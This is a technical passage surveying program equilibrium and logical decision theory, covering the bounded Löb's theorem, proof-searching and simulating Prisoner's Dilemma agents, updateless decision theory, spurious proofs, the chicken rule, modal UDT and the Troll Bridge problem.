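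### Löb's theorem with a length limit

The proof of Löb's theorem moves freely from "φ is provable" to "it is provable that φ is provable". With a length limit this step has a cost, because a proof that a k-character proof exists takes up characters of its own. Critch's version of the theorem keeps track of the cost. It makes these assumptions about the formal system S:

- S can express every computable function.
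- S can write the number k in roughly log k symbols, as binary notation does. PA's usual notation writes 5 as SSSSS0, which would be far too long for large numbers.
- Proofs can define abbreviations, so a long expression needs to appear in full only once.
- If a statement has a proof of k characters, S can prove this fact in at most E(k) characters, where E is a computable function.

Critch expects E(k) to be at most a constant multiple of k in practical proof systems, since checking a proof is mostly comparing strings. The theorem, stated here under that assumption, concerns a statement p(k) about the number k and a computable function f that eventually outgrows every constant multiple of log k.

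If S proves "for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)", then there is a threshold k̂ such that S proves "for every k greater than k̂, p(k)".

If E grows faster than this, f has to grow faster too.

The proof follows the one for the ordinary theorem, with a count of characters at each step. Choose a function g that outgrows every multiple of log k but grows more slowly than f. Let ψ(k) be a sentence that means "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".

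1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. S can prove that it does in at most E(g(k)) characters. Combining the two proofs gives a proof of p(k), and the extra text needed to combine them is only a multiple of log k. For large k the total is less than f(k).
2. By the premise, p(k) then holds. So S proves, for all large k, that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k). This is ψ(k) itself.
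3. Steps 1 and 2 form a single proof, of some fixed length, that ψ(k) holds for all large k. A proof for one particular k needs only an extra line that substitutes the number, which takes about log k characters.
4. For large k, this proof is shorter than g(k). So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) characters, and by step 2, p(k) holds.

To apply the theorem to FairBot(k) playing against its own copy, let p(k) be "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the search finds it and FairBot(k) cooperates. S can prove this from the code, so the premise holds with f(k) = k, which outgrows every multiple of log k. So the two agents cooperate when k is above the threshold. The proof fits within the budget because a larger k barely lengthens it. If k rises from 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰, the agents can search proofs 10⁵⁰ times as long, but writing k takes only 166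 more binary digits.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who had around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% wrongly predicted that the search would run out of budget and the program would defect.

The two agents don't need the same code or budget. Critch calls an agent *G-fair* if it cooperates whenever a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters shows that its opponent cooperates, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's source code. The G(ℓ) term allows for the longer proofs that longer programs require. He proves that if G grows fast enough, any two G-fair agents cooperate once both their budgets exceed some threshold.

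### Below the threshold

Critch proves that a threshold exists but does not calculate it. A Haskell program computes matches between modal agents, and Critch and colleagues list extending it as an open problem. The extended program would also return the proof length each search needs.

If k is too small, both FairBots defect. When FairBot(k) finds no proof within k characters, it defects, so the statement that it cooperates is false, and a sound system has no proof of it at any length. A larger budget in the agents' own code changes the outcome because it changes the statement they are trying to prove. Both agents need a large enough budget. If only one agent's budget is too small, that agent defects, so the other cannot prove that its opponent cooperates and defects as well.

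The budget also matters in matches that need no self-reference. Critch and colleagues consider an agent that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. With a budget of k = 10 characters, it cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With k = 10⁹, about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

Exhaustive search is extremely slow. The sample code by Critch and colleagues tries every string of up to k characters, using Python's 100 printable characters. For k = 10 there are about 10²⁰ strings, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 3,000 years. Each further character multiplies the time by 100. A successful search can stop early, but FairBot's search against DefectBot fails, so it has to try every string.

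Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they find it in a fraction of a second. But choosing this order assumes that the designers know what kind of opponent to expect, which partly brings back CliqueBot's need for an exact copy. A practical program would need heuristics that find proofs about a range of opponents. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two such programs, written for an existing proof assistant such as HOL or Coq, could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave building them as an open problem.

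### Cooperating unless there is proof of defection

The agent that cooperates with DefectBot at k = 10 is CUPOD(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Critch and colleagues compare it with DUPOC(k), "defect unless proof of cooperation", their name for the bounded FairBot. CUPOD sounds friendlier, since it never defects against an opponent that cooperates, as long as its proof system is sound. DUPOC instead never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

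Two copies of DUPOC(k), however, cooperate with each other, and two copies of CUPOD(k) defect, provided k is large. The CUPOD result follows from the bounded theorem in the same way. Let p(k) be "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the search finds it and CUPOD(k) defects, so the theorem's premise holds and p(k) is true for k above the threshold.

CUPOD is the bounded form of the reversed FairBot from the last section, and two copies of it likewise make the move that requires a proof, which is to defect. Its description is misleading because it emphasizes the default move, which CUPOD makes only if its search fails. CUPOD still never exploits an opponent, since both copies defect. If k is small enough, two CUPODs find no proof and cooperate, so giving them more computing power makes both worse off.

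Critch and colleagues apply this to human institutions that can inspect each other's rules. Two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they become transparent while keeping CUPOD-like policies, a prediction of defection could be self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues therefore recommend that institutions which expect to reveal their inner workings adopt DUPOC-like policies first. The analogy is suggestive, but the theorem requires each side to be able to reason about the other's reasoning and always act on the conclusion, which few organisations do.

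The outcome of DUPOC(k) against CUPOD(k) is an open problem. Critch and colleagues conjecture that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The chain of worlds from the last section gives the same result for unlimited searches. In world 0 everything counts as provable, so DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. In world 1, DUPOC defects because CUPOD defected in world 0, and CUPOD cooperates because DUPOC cooperated there. The same holds in every later world, so neither search finds a proof. Limited searches are harder to analyze because each is a finite calculation, so if one fails, S can prove that it fails. The obvious proof lists every string and is far longer than k, but proving the conjecture would require ruling out any proof short enough for the searches to find. Critch and colleagues also leave open whether PrudentBot has a bounded version.

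The results don't depend on the agents being deterministic. In a randomised version of DUPOC, each agent searches for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. For large k and q ≥ 0.5, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1. With q = 0.95, this lower bound is 0.90, or about 0.9025 if the agents' random choices are independent.

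### Simulation that stops at random

An agent can avoid proofs altogether by running its opponent's code. Two agents that simply simulate each other never finish, as the first section explained. Caspar Oesterheld's solution, in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), is to let the simulation stop at random. His program, the *ε-grounded FairBot*, does the following:

1. With some small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
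2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its move.

Suppose two of these programs, X and Y, meet. X doesn't stop at once, so it simulates Y. The simulated Y doesn't stop either, so it simulates X, and this inner X happens to stop and cooperates. The simulated Y copies that move, and so does the real X. However long the chain is, the last program cooperates and every program above it does the same, so X and Y both cooperate unless the chain never ends, which has probability zero.

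Let L be the expected number of runs in the chain, counting the real one. The real run always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it starts a simulation, which begins a chain with the same expected length L. So L = 1 + (1 − ε)L, which gives L = 1/ε. With ε = 0.05, a player needs 20 runs on average, of which 19 are simulations. The chance of needing more than 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%.

A player facing this program can't gain by defecting, as long as ε isn't too large. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, the grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With the payoffs used so far (2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 and 0 if only one defects), the opponent's expected score is

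1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

The opponent's expected score rises with q whenever ε is below one half, so its best reply is to always cooperate. With ε = 0.05, an opponent that always defects scores 1.10 and one that always cooperates scores 2. Oesterheld uses a game in which mutual cooperation scores 3 and defecting against a cooperator scores 4, and there the same result holds for ε below two thirds.

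Unlike the proof-based FairBot, this program can be exploited a little. It cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time, so it scores 0.95 instead of 1. A smaller ε reduces the loss but lengthens the chain. At ε = 0.01, the score is 0.99 and the expected number of runs is 100.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Each level of simulation corresponds to a round, although the players meet only once. The program is easy to write, and it works against opponents that nobody could prove anything about, such as a large neural network. Critch and colleagues argue that proof search can still be faster than mutual simulation if it first tries the statements that would end the regress early. That is plausible for a pair of FairBots whose designers expect each other,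 but the 20 runs require no such preparation.

### When a proof searcher meets a simulator

If the players choose their programs independently, one may submit a proof searcher and the other a simulator. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows that these usually cooperate. Take FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot, with unlimited proof search:

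1. If PA proves that the grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates, by its definition.
2. If FairBot cooperates, the grounded FairBot does too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move.
3. So PA proves that if the grounded FairBot's cooperation is provable, it cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that it cooperates.
4. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

PA has no built-in notion of probability, so Oesterheld treats the grounded FairBot as a deterministic program that receives an endless string of random bits. If ε is 1/8, for example, the program cooperates outright when the first three bits are all 0, and a proof in PA only needs to cover that case and the case where at least one of them is 1.

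The argument is even shorter for CIMCIC, another agent from the paper by Critch and colleagues. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Step 2 proves this directly for the grounded FairBot, so the argument doesn't need Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that provably defect against DefectBot, so it must be changed to cooperate with the grounded FairBot, which cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld relaxes the test so that the opponent must defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, they cooperate when θ is 0.95, but when θ is 0.96, PrudentBot defects and the grounded FairBot cooperates with it only 5% of the time. When ε and θ are within these limits, any two of the four programs (FairBot, CIMCIC, the relaxed PrudentBot and the grounded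 FairBot) cooperate and form a Nash equilibrium. CliqueBot is not compatible with any of them.

Oesterheld finds these results reassuring, since designers who chose quite different methods would still cooperate. However, the proofs assume unlimited search, and he sets aside the complications that a limit would introduce. A limit would also affect the grounded FairBot's running time, which depends on its opponent's because simulating a proof searcher means carrying out its search. "Robust" also has no formal definition in this work. Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that it remains an intuitive notion, and that a game theorist who visited his poster at a conference found this strange.

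### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that programs that compare source code can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. Cooper and colleagues ask whether simulation can sustain as wide a range of payoffs.

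The original grounded program uses only one simulated move, so it can't react to a longer history. With three players, it also may never halt. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts almost two more on average. With ε = 0.05, the probability that the process ever ends is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5%.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program set the depth of its simulation in advance. The program reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the players, itself included, and gives each simulated program the same sequence with some of the initial numbers removed. The simulated programs therefore reach a lower count, so the process must end. The program can then respond to the whole simulated history,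 as a player in a repeated game would. The number of simulations still multiplies at each level, so the expected running time is infinite for small ε unless the program stores and reuses results. With reuse, the expected time is polynomial in 1/ε as long as the strategy itself is quick to compute.

When all players can read the same random sequence, these programs achieve a full folk theorem for any number of players, provided each player gets strictly more than the others could hold it down to. A game with three pirates shows that this fails when each player has only its own random sequence. The pirates get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, but this stops a defector only if two pirates do it, in which case everyone gets 9. So to punish pirate 1, the other two must hire lawyers together.

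Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, in a way that is fixed across all the simulations. The other two each independently detect this with probability at most 3/4, so both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 then averages 10.75 pieces, more than the 10 she gets from cooperating. If the others punish her by defecting instead, she still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no program that uses its opponents' code only by running it can sustain full cooperation here. Their proof assumes a mild condition that stops programs from punishing others by refusing to halt.

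The folk theorem does hold without shared randomness, again with the strict inequality, if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above is such a game, because each player starts with 1, gains 2 if the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating.

In some games, a player needs to simulate the same opponent more than once. In an example by Cooper and colleagues, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, who receives double. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or be fair and return $4. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money if the simulated player 2 is fair. If player 2 is always fair, it gets $2. If it is fair with probability 0.75, it receives the money 75% of the time and keeps an average of $3 when it does, so it gets $2.25 on average. If player 1 simulates twice and requires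 both results to be fair, that second strategy yields about $1.69, and player 2 does best by always being fair.

### Programs that language models write and read

In tournaments with human authors, some programs have used simple checks on the opponent's text instead of proofs or simulation. Filan took part in a tournament for short JavaScript programs, which were disqualified if they ran too long. He found that such checks were better than nothing, but they are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls that the winner of an earlier tournament, around 2014, contained words that other programs were looking for and defected anyway.

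A large language model might do better, because it can judge what a piece of code does. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a model receives the source code of the opponent's strategy and writes a program that responds to it. The model then revises its program using scores from play and tests of whether the code runs. The players take turns, each responding to the other's latest program. Lin and colleagues report that the method solves several standard coordination games and Level-Based Foraging, a cooperative task on a grid. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (NeurIPS 2025) as the first work to use language models as approximate interpreters in this setting. That work relies mainly on prompting, without a separate procedure for improving the code.

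Lin and colleagues do not use proof search. They describe their method as a relaxation of formal verification, which is impossible in general and, in their view, too brittle. Their method gives up FairBot's guarantee against exploitation, because a language model can misread a program, particularly one written to mislead it. Coordination games are a mild test of this weakness, because players who have settled on a good outcome have no reason to deviate, whereas an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma would gain from being misread.

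## Proving what follows from one's own action

FairBot and PrudentBot predict only what the opponent will do, then choose a move by a rule their designer fixed. An agent without such a rule has to compare its own possible actions, using statements of the form "if I do a, the outcome is u". The first section showed why it isn't enough for these statements to be true. The agents in this section therefore search a formal system for proofs of them and choose the action with the best proven outcome.

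### Changing the action or changing the algorithm

Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, works out what would happen if the agent took a given action by using a graph of causes in which the agent's action is a single node. It cuts that node off from its causes, sets it to the given action, and calculates the effects. Soares and Fallenstein show how this fails in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Changing one program's node leaves the other's unchanged, so both programs defect and score 1 each, when they could have scored 2 each by both cooperating.

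Updateless decision theory (UDT), whose central idea Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky found independently, supposes a change in the output of the algorithm that both programs run. Both programs cooperate if the algorithm outputs C and defect if it outputs D, so it outputs C. This could also be drawn as a graph with a node for the algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein see two obstacles. Using UDT requires recognising which parts of the world run the same algorithm, even if a copy is written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. It is also unclear how a change in one algorithm's output should affect others that correlate with it but never refer to it.

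Proof search can account for the agent's copies without first locating them. If the world is a program that contains the agent, a proof of "if the agent outputs a, the world outputs u" accounts for every place where the agent's output matters.

### Slepnev's agent of 2010

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes an agent of this kind. The program world() calls the program agent() and returns a payoff, and agent() has the source code of both. It does the following:

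1. Search all proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u".
2. When the search ends, take the theorem with the largest u and output its a.

In Newcomb's problem, let output 1 mean taking only the opaque box and output 2 mean taking both. The world program puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if agent() is 1 and nothing if it is 2. Substituting each number into the code gives two theorems with short proofs: output 1 implies $1,000,000, and output 2 implies $1,000. Neither proof uses the source code of agent(). The agent outputs 1 and gets $1,000,000.

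If PA is consistent and the length limit is high enough, the agent finds only one payoff for output 2, the action it rejects, even though the premise that it outputs 2 is false and a false premise implies anything. Suppose the search also found a proof that output 2 implies $42. The two theorems would give different payoffs for output 2, so PA would prove that the agent does not output 2, and therefore that output 2 implies a billion dollars. If that last proof is within the length limit, the agent finds it and outputs 2. A bounded search is a finite calculation, so PA would also prove that the agent outputs 2, which would make PA inconsistent.

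The agent itself can't complete this argument, because it would have to prove that PA is consistent. This is fortunate, because if the agent could prove in advance that it outputs 1, it could also prove every conditional that begins "if the agent outputs 2".

The argument's weak point is its limit on proof length. The limit must be large enough to fit proofs of the absurd consequences of a contradiction, and Slepnev later objected that nothing in the world program determines how large it should be. Without a limit, the agent needs some other rule for when to stop searching, and it may stop at the wrong theorem.

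### Five dollars or ten

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an easy decision in which an agent acts on the wrong theorem. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and the world program outputs the amount the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof of "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. No such proof should exist, but if the search is long enough, the agent finds one and takes the $5.

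Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half has a false premise and is true as well.
3. So if P is provable, P is true, and PA can verify this from the agent's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

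This is a *spurious proof*. It is valid, but the conditional about the $10 holds only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Searching longer doesn't correct the mistake, since it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

The chain of worlds from the second section gives the same result for an unlimited search. In world 0 everything counts as provable, so the agent takes the $5, which makes P true there. P is then provable in world 1, so the agent takes the $5 again, and so on up the chain. As with the reversed FairBot, the agent ends up taking the action that requires a proof, and here its designer chose to require a proof for the worse action.

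An agent that treats the two bills alike does better, but not reliably. Suppose it searches for proofs of what each action yields, shortest first, and takes the better action. In this world it takes the $10, because the non-spurious proofs are very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that a spurious proof can also be short, and it hardly lengthens when the world becomes harder to predict, because it doesn't involve working out what the world does. If an equivalent but much more complicated program replaces the world, the agent may find the spurious proof first.

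A spurious proof can also come from outside the agent. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) considers an agent that accepts a proof as input. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it solves the problem on its own. The proof could come from a helper that searches without limit for a proof that a bad action is best. If such a proof exists, the helper finds it and the agent acts on it, which makes the conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists. Slepnev credits Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs are a problem for agents of this kind.

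Demski and Garrabrant argue that spurious proofs can survive an agent's uncertainty about its own action, contrary to a popular suggestion. Real machines always have some of this uncertainty, but an agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can make the whole argument on the assumption that it does. Uncertainty also doesn't guarantee sensible conditionals. For example, an agent might almost always turn left, and turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It may conclude that turning right goes with being broken and has terrible results, and always turn left for that reason alone.

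A related proposal gives the agent a small chance of acting at random, so that no action has probability zero. Slepnev objected, in the discussion under his 2011 post, that all copies of the agent would then need the same random source. If the agent in Newcomb's problem and the predictor's copy of it randomise separately, a random choice by one reveals nothing about the other. But a designer who gives them a shared source has in effect told the agent where its copies are, which the agent was supposed to work out by proof search.

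### Doing what is proved not to be done

Spurious proofs work by way of "the agent does not take a". The repair by Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov makes sure that the formal system never proves such a statement. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives both the agent A and the world U access to a halting oracle. A uses it only as a provability oracle: a program that looks for a proof and stops when it finds one will halt exactly if the proof exists, so the oracle can tell A whether S, a formal system such as PA, proves a given statement. A then does the following:

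1. If S proves A() ≠ a for some action a, output a.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "A() = a implies U() = u". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Output the action with the highest payoff found.

Slepnev calls step 1, now known as the chicken rule, "playing chicken with the universe". Nesov had stated it some months earlier as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity", and later saw how well it works with an oracle.

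If S is sound, step 1 never applies, because a proof of A() ≠ a would make A output a, and S would have proved something false. The rule still matters because it prevents a sound S from proving A() ≠ a.

Newcomb's problem takes two lemmas. Output 1 is again the opaque box alone.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000". Both follow from the code of U, without using the code of A.

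**Lemma 2.** S proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it proved "A() = 1 implies U() = 42". With Lemma 1, S would prove A() ≠ 1, since 42 is not 1,000,000. By step 1, A would then output 1, and S would have proved a falsehood. The same argument covers action 2.

Step 2 therefore finds exactly one payoff for each action, $1,000,000 for action 1 and $1,000 for the other. Step 3 outputs 1, and A gets $1,000,000. The argument works even if U doesn't mark where A occurs. If someone scrambles U but S proves the scrambled program equivalent to the original, A finds the same two theorems.

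Lemma 2 relies on soundness. Slepnev first wrote that a wrong theorem would make S inconsistent, then corrected this to "unsound" after a reader's comment. Suppose A checks action 1 before action 2. If S proved A() ≠ 1, it could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that A() = 1, so a consistent S cannot prove A() ≠ 1. But if S proved A() ≠ 2, it could prove A() = 2 only by also proving that the check of action 1 had failed, and a consistent S never proves that a search through its own proofs fails. S could therefore prove the false statement A() ≠ 2 and remain consistent.

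This can cost A the million. Let S be PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". S is consistent but unsound. It proves that PA proves every statement, and therefore that S does too, including A() ≠ 1. S then proves that A outputs 1 in step 1, and so that A() ≠ 2. The real A finds no proof of A() ≠ 1, because S is consistent and proves A() = 1. It does find the proof of A() ≠ 2, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

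With PA as the system, the chain of worlds shows what the chicken rule does:

| World | What step 1 finds | A's output | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a proof of A() ≠ 1, because everything counts as provable | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | a proof of A() ≠ 2, because A outputs 1 in world 0 | 2 | $1,000 |
| 2 and up | nothing | 1, by steps 2 and 3 | $1,000,000 |

PA proves a conditional about action 2 only if it holds in every world, and A takes action 2 in world 1. So the theorem "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000" is about a world in which A takes both boxes, although some false statements of arithmetic hold in that world. If A took action 2 in no world, PA would prove every conditional about action 2. The table also shows that PA can't prove what A does, but PA+2 can.

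Slepnev claims that the result is optimal in a precise sense: if S proves that some action is the best, A takes it, even though A and U are deterministic and A has the code of both. S cannot prove what A actually outputs.

### Modal UDT

The same agent has a simpler form in provability logic. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2017) uses a sentence A for an action and a sentence O for a good outcome. A is true exactly when PA proves "A implies O". If O is the same statement as A, then "A implies O" is trivially provable, so A and O are both true. If O is the negation of A, then A is equivalent to □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, A is false and O is true. In both cases A takes the value that makes O true, even though arithmetic statements don't cause one another.

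With more actions and outcomes, this becomes *modal UDT*:

1. Go through the outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome go through the actions in a fixed order.
2. If PA proves "if I take this action, this outcome follows", take the action and stop.
3. If nothing is provable, take a default action.

Soares and Fallenstein apply this procedure to the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. The agent begins with the best outcome, a score of 3. It finds no proof that either action leads to 3, because the copy makes the same choice it does. It then tries a score of 2, proves that cooperating leads to it, and cooperates.

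The algorithm behaves as if it had a chicken rule, although it contains none. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take action a. Then PA also proves that a leads to the best outcome, since a false premise implies anything, so the search stops at the best outcome. Because PA is sound, the agent can't take a. It takes another action that provably leads to the best outcome, and gets that outcome. Soares and Fallenstein take this result from Benson-Tilsen (2014), whose report analyses proof-searching agents that know too much about themselves.

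Spurious proofs can still exist, but they do no harm. In a comment on Slepnev's post, Fallenstein gives the example of choosing between $5 and $10. If the algorithm checks the $10 bill first, PA proves that the agent takes it, and therefore also proves that taking the $5 would yield $10. This second proof is spurious, but the agent gets the $10 anyway. If the algorithm checks the $5 bill first, the agent takes the $5 in world 0 and the $10 in every later world, so PA cannot prove which bill the agent takes and no spurious proof arises.

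This protection works only for an agent that reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same search to a program that always outputs Low, in a world where High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program never outputs Med, so it also proves that Med would lead to an outcome worth 3. If the search reaches Med before High, it returns Med as the program's best action.

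### Fair problems and evil ones

A decision problem is *fair* if the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how the agent chose it. In provability logic, this means GL proves that two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. The version of Newcomb's problem above is fair in this sense. One might hope that a good decision theory does at least as well as any other on every fair problem.

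No decision theory gets the best outcome on every fair problem. For any decision theory T, there is an "evil" problem whose payoffs are set by computing what T would do when facing that same problem. An agent that acts as T does gets the second-best outcome, and an agent that acts differently gets the best. The problem is fair because T's choice is a fixed fact and the outcome depends only on the agent's action. Yet T always gets the second-best outcome, while a program that ignores everything and takes one particular other action gets the best. TrollBot and the contrary program K use the same trick.

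Fallenstein, with Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares, proved a weaker optimality result. For every provably fair problem, there is a finite set of true axioms such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA plus those axioms, gets the best outcome any agent could get.

To prove this, let the added axioms list the true outcome of each action, and let a* be an action with the best outcome.

1. The enlarged system proves that taking a* leads to the best outcome, because that is one of its axioms.
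2. Suppose the search came across a theorem that promised something better first. The agent would take that action, and since the system is sound, the better outcome would really follow. But no action has a better outcome.
3. So the agent gets the best outcome.

Although the axioms in this proof already contain the answer, consistency axioms alone are enough. For each provably fair problem, modal UDT does as well as possible if it searches PA+n and n is large enough. An example is the two-action evil problem aimed at modal UDT with PA. By the chain of worlds, that agent tries action 1 in world 0 and action 2 in world 1, then settles on action 1. PA+2 proves this, so modal UDT with PA+2 takes action 2 and gets the best outcome. The PA+2 agent has its own evil problem, which an agent with a stronger system can solve. No single system is enough for every problem, so the theorem doesn't help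 a designer who must choose a system before knowing the problem.

The result compares modal UDT with other agents put in its place. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein says the important question seems to be whether the same agent would have done better with a different action. The group discussed both comparisons on the first morning of Easwaran's visit and chose to compare different agents because that looked easier to analyse.

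### The price of the rule

Under the chicken rule, the agent does whatever S proves it won't do, however harmful. If an agent controls a reactor and S proves that it will never open the valve, the agent opens the valve. The standard reply is that a sound system never proves such a thing, so the agent never has to act on the rule. This is convincing for PA, whose soundness few people doubt. It is less convincing when a designer wants a stronger system to deal with evil problems, because every new axiom could be false. The Newcomb example above shows what a single false axiom can do. Modal UDT is also vulnerable, because its search has the same effect without an explicit rule.

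Another objection is that the consequences of an action should not depend on which system is used to reason about them. In the Newcomb example, PA proves exactly one payoff for taking both boxes, but PA+2 proves that A takes one box, and so proves every payoff for taking both. Fallenstein responds by defining action a as leading to outcome o, according to a given system, if the system proves that a implies o and does not prove that the agent avoids a. For the program that always outputs Low, this definition gives no outcome for Med, whereas the plain search gave a wrong one. If every action leads to some outcome in this sense, modal UDT takes the action that leads to the best one.

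This makes the conditionals reliable, but they still depend on the proof system, and the system's strength affects what the agent does. Modal UDT runs a series of proof searches, and a later search may need the fact that an earlier one failed, which PA cannot prove. PrudentBot had the same problem. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* therefore defines an "escalating" version whose nth search uses PA+n, so that each search can rely on the consistency of the earlier systems.

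In some problems, an action has no provable outcome. If action 1 has a good payoff exactly when PA is consistent and action 2 has one exactly when it isn't, PA proves nothing useful about either, and modal UDT takes its default action, which may be the wrong one. Slepnev's 2011 agent gives up. A commenter proposed that it count a missing payoff as zero and continue. Slepnev agreed that this would run, but didn't want to call the result optimal, because missing payoffs are common in games between players that differ. The agent's reasoning is trivial when the players have the same code and payoffs. Slepnev thought the case of different code was moderately difficult, and he didn't know how to start on the case of different payoffs.

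Probabilities seem a natural way to fill the gaps, and Soares and Fallenstein note that a world with chance in it needs them anyway. But a module that estimates probabilities can mislead the agent even if it assigns high probabilities only to true statements. Suppose a world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and the module gives 99% to both "action 1 implies 1" and "action 2 implies 5". The agent takes action 2, and both statements turn out to be true. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post gave this example, and Slepnev concluded that the difference between truth and provability may be "the heart of decision theory".

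### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule removes the harmful spurious proofs, but Löb's theorem can still lead an agent to a bad decision in another way. *Troll Bridge* (Demski 2019) describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the simplest version means that PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, −10 for being blown up, and 0 for staying away.

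The result is due to Sam Eisenstat. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives his mathematical version, without the troll. In it, the agent takes the risky action if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes the safe one. The argument is applied to the bridge below, and every step up to the fifth can be carried out in PA.

1. Suppose PA proves "crossing leads to −10", and suppose the agent crosses.
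2. By its rule, the agent crosses only if PA proves "crossing leads to 10". PA therefore proves both conditionals, and so proves that the agent does not cross.
3. But the agent crosses because its search succeeded, and PA can verify a successful search. So PA also proves that the agent crosses, and PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10. So if PA proves "crossing leads to −10", then crossing does lead to −10.
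5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "crossing leads to −10".
6. If PA also proved that crossing leads to 10, it would prove that the agent does not cross, and the agent would cross. Since PA is sound, there is no such proof, and the agent stays away.

In the chain of worlds, the agent crosses only in world 0, where PA is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. In world 1 and every later world, it stays off the bridge because of the explosion in world 0. World 0 is therefore the only basis for what PA proves about crossing.

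Demski objects to the agent's reason for refusing to cross, not to the refusal itself. An agent that acts only on proof can't be expected to cross a bridge whose safety depends on the consistency of its own system, which it cannot prove. But the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead, it is certain that the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

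A commenter whom Demski calls Stuart objected that the argument depends on details of the agent's code. It does.

Slepnev's 2011 agent can face the same bridge with a chicken rule that checks staying before crossing. It stays in world 0. In world 1 the rule makes it cross, and the crossing is safe because PA is consistent there. From world 2 onward, PA proves that crossing yields 10, so the agent crosses. Demski replies that it is already worrying if a detail like the order of the checks decides the outcome, and that the troll can adapt. If the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because of the chicken rule, the bridge blows up in world 1 and the agent stays in every later world.

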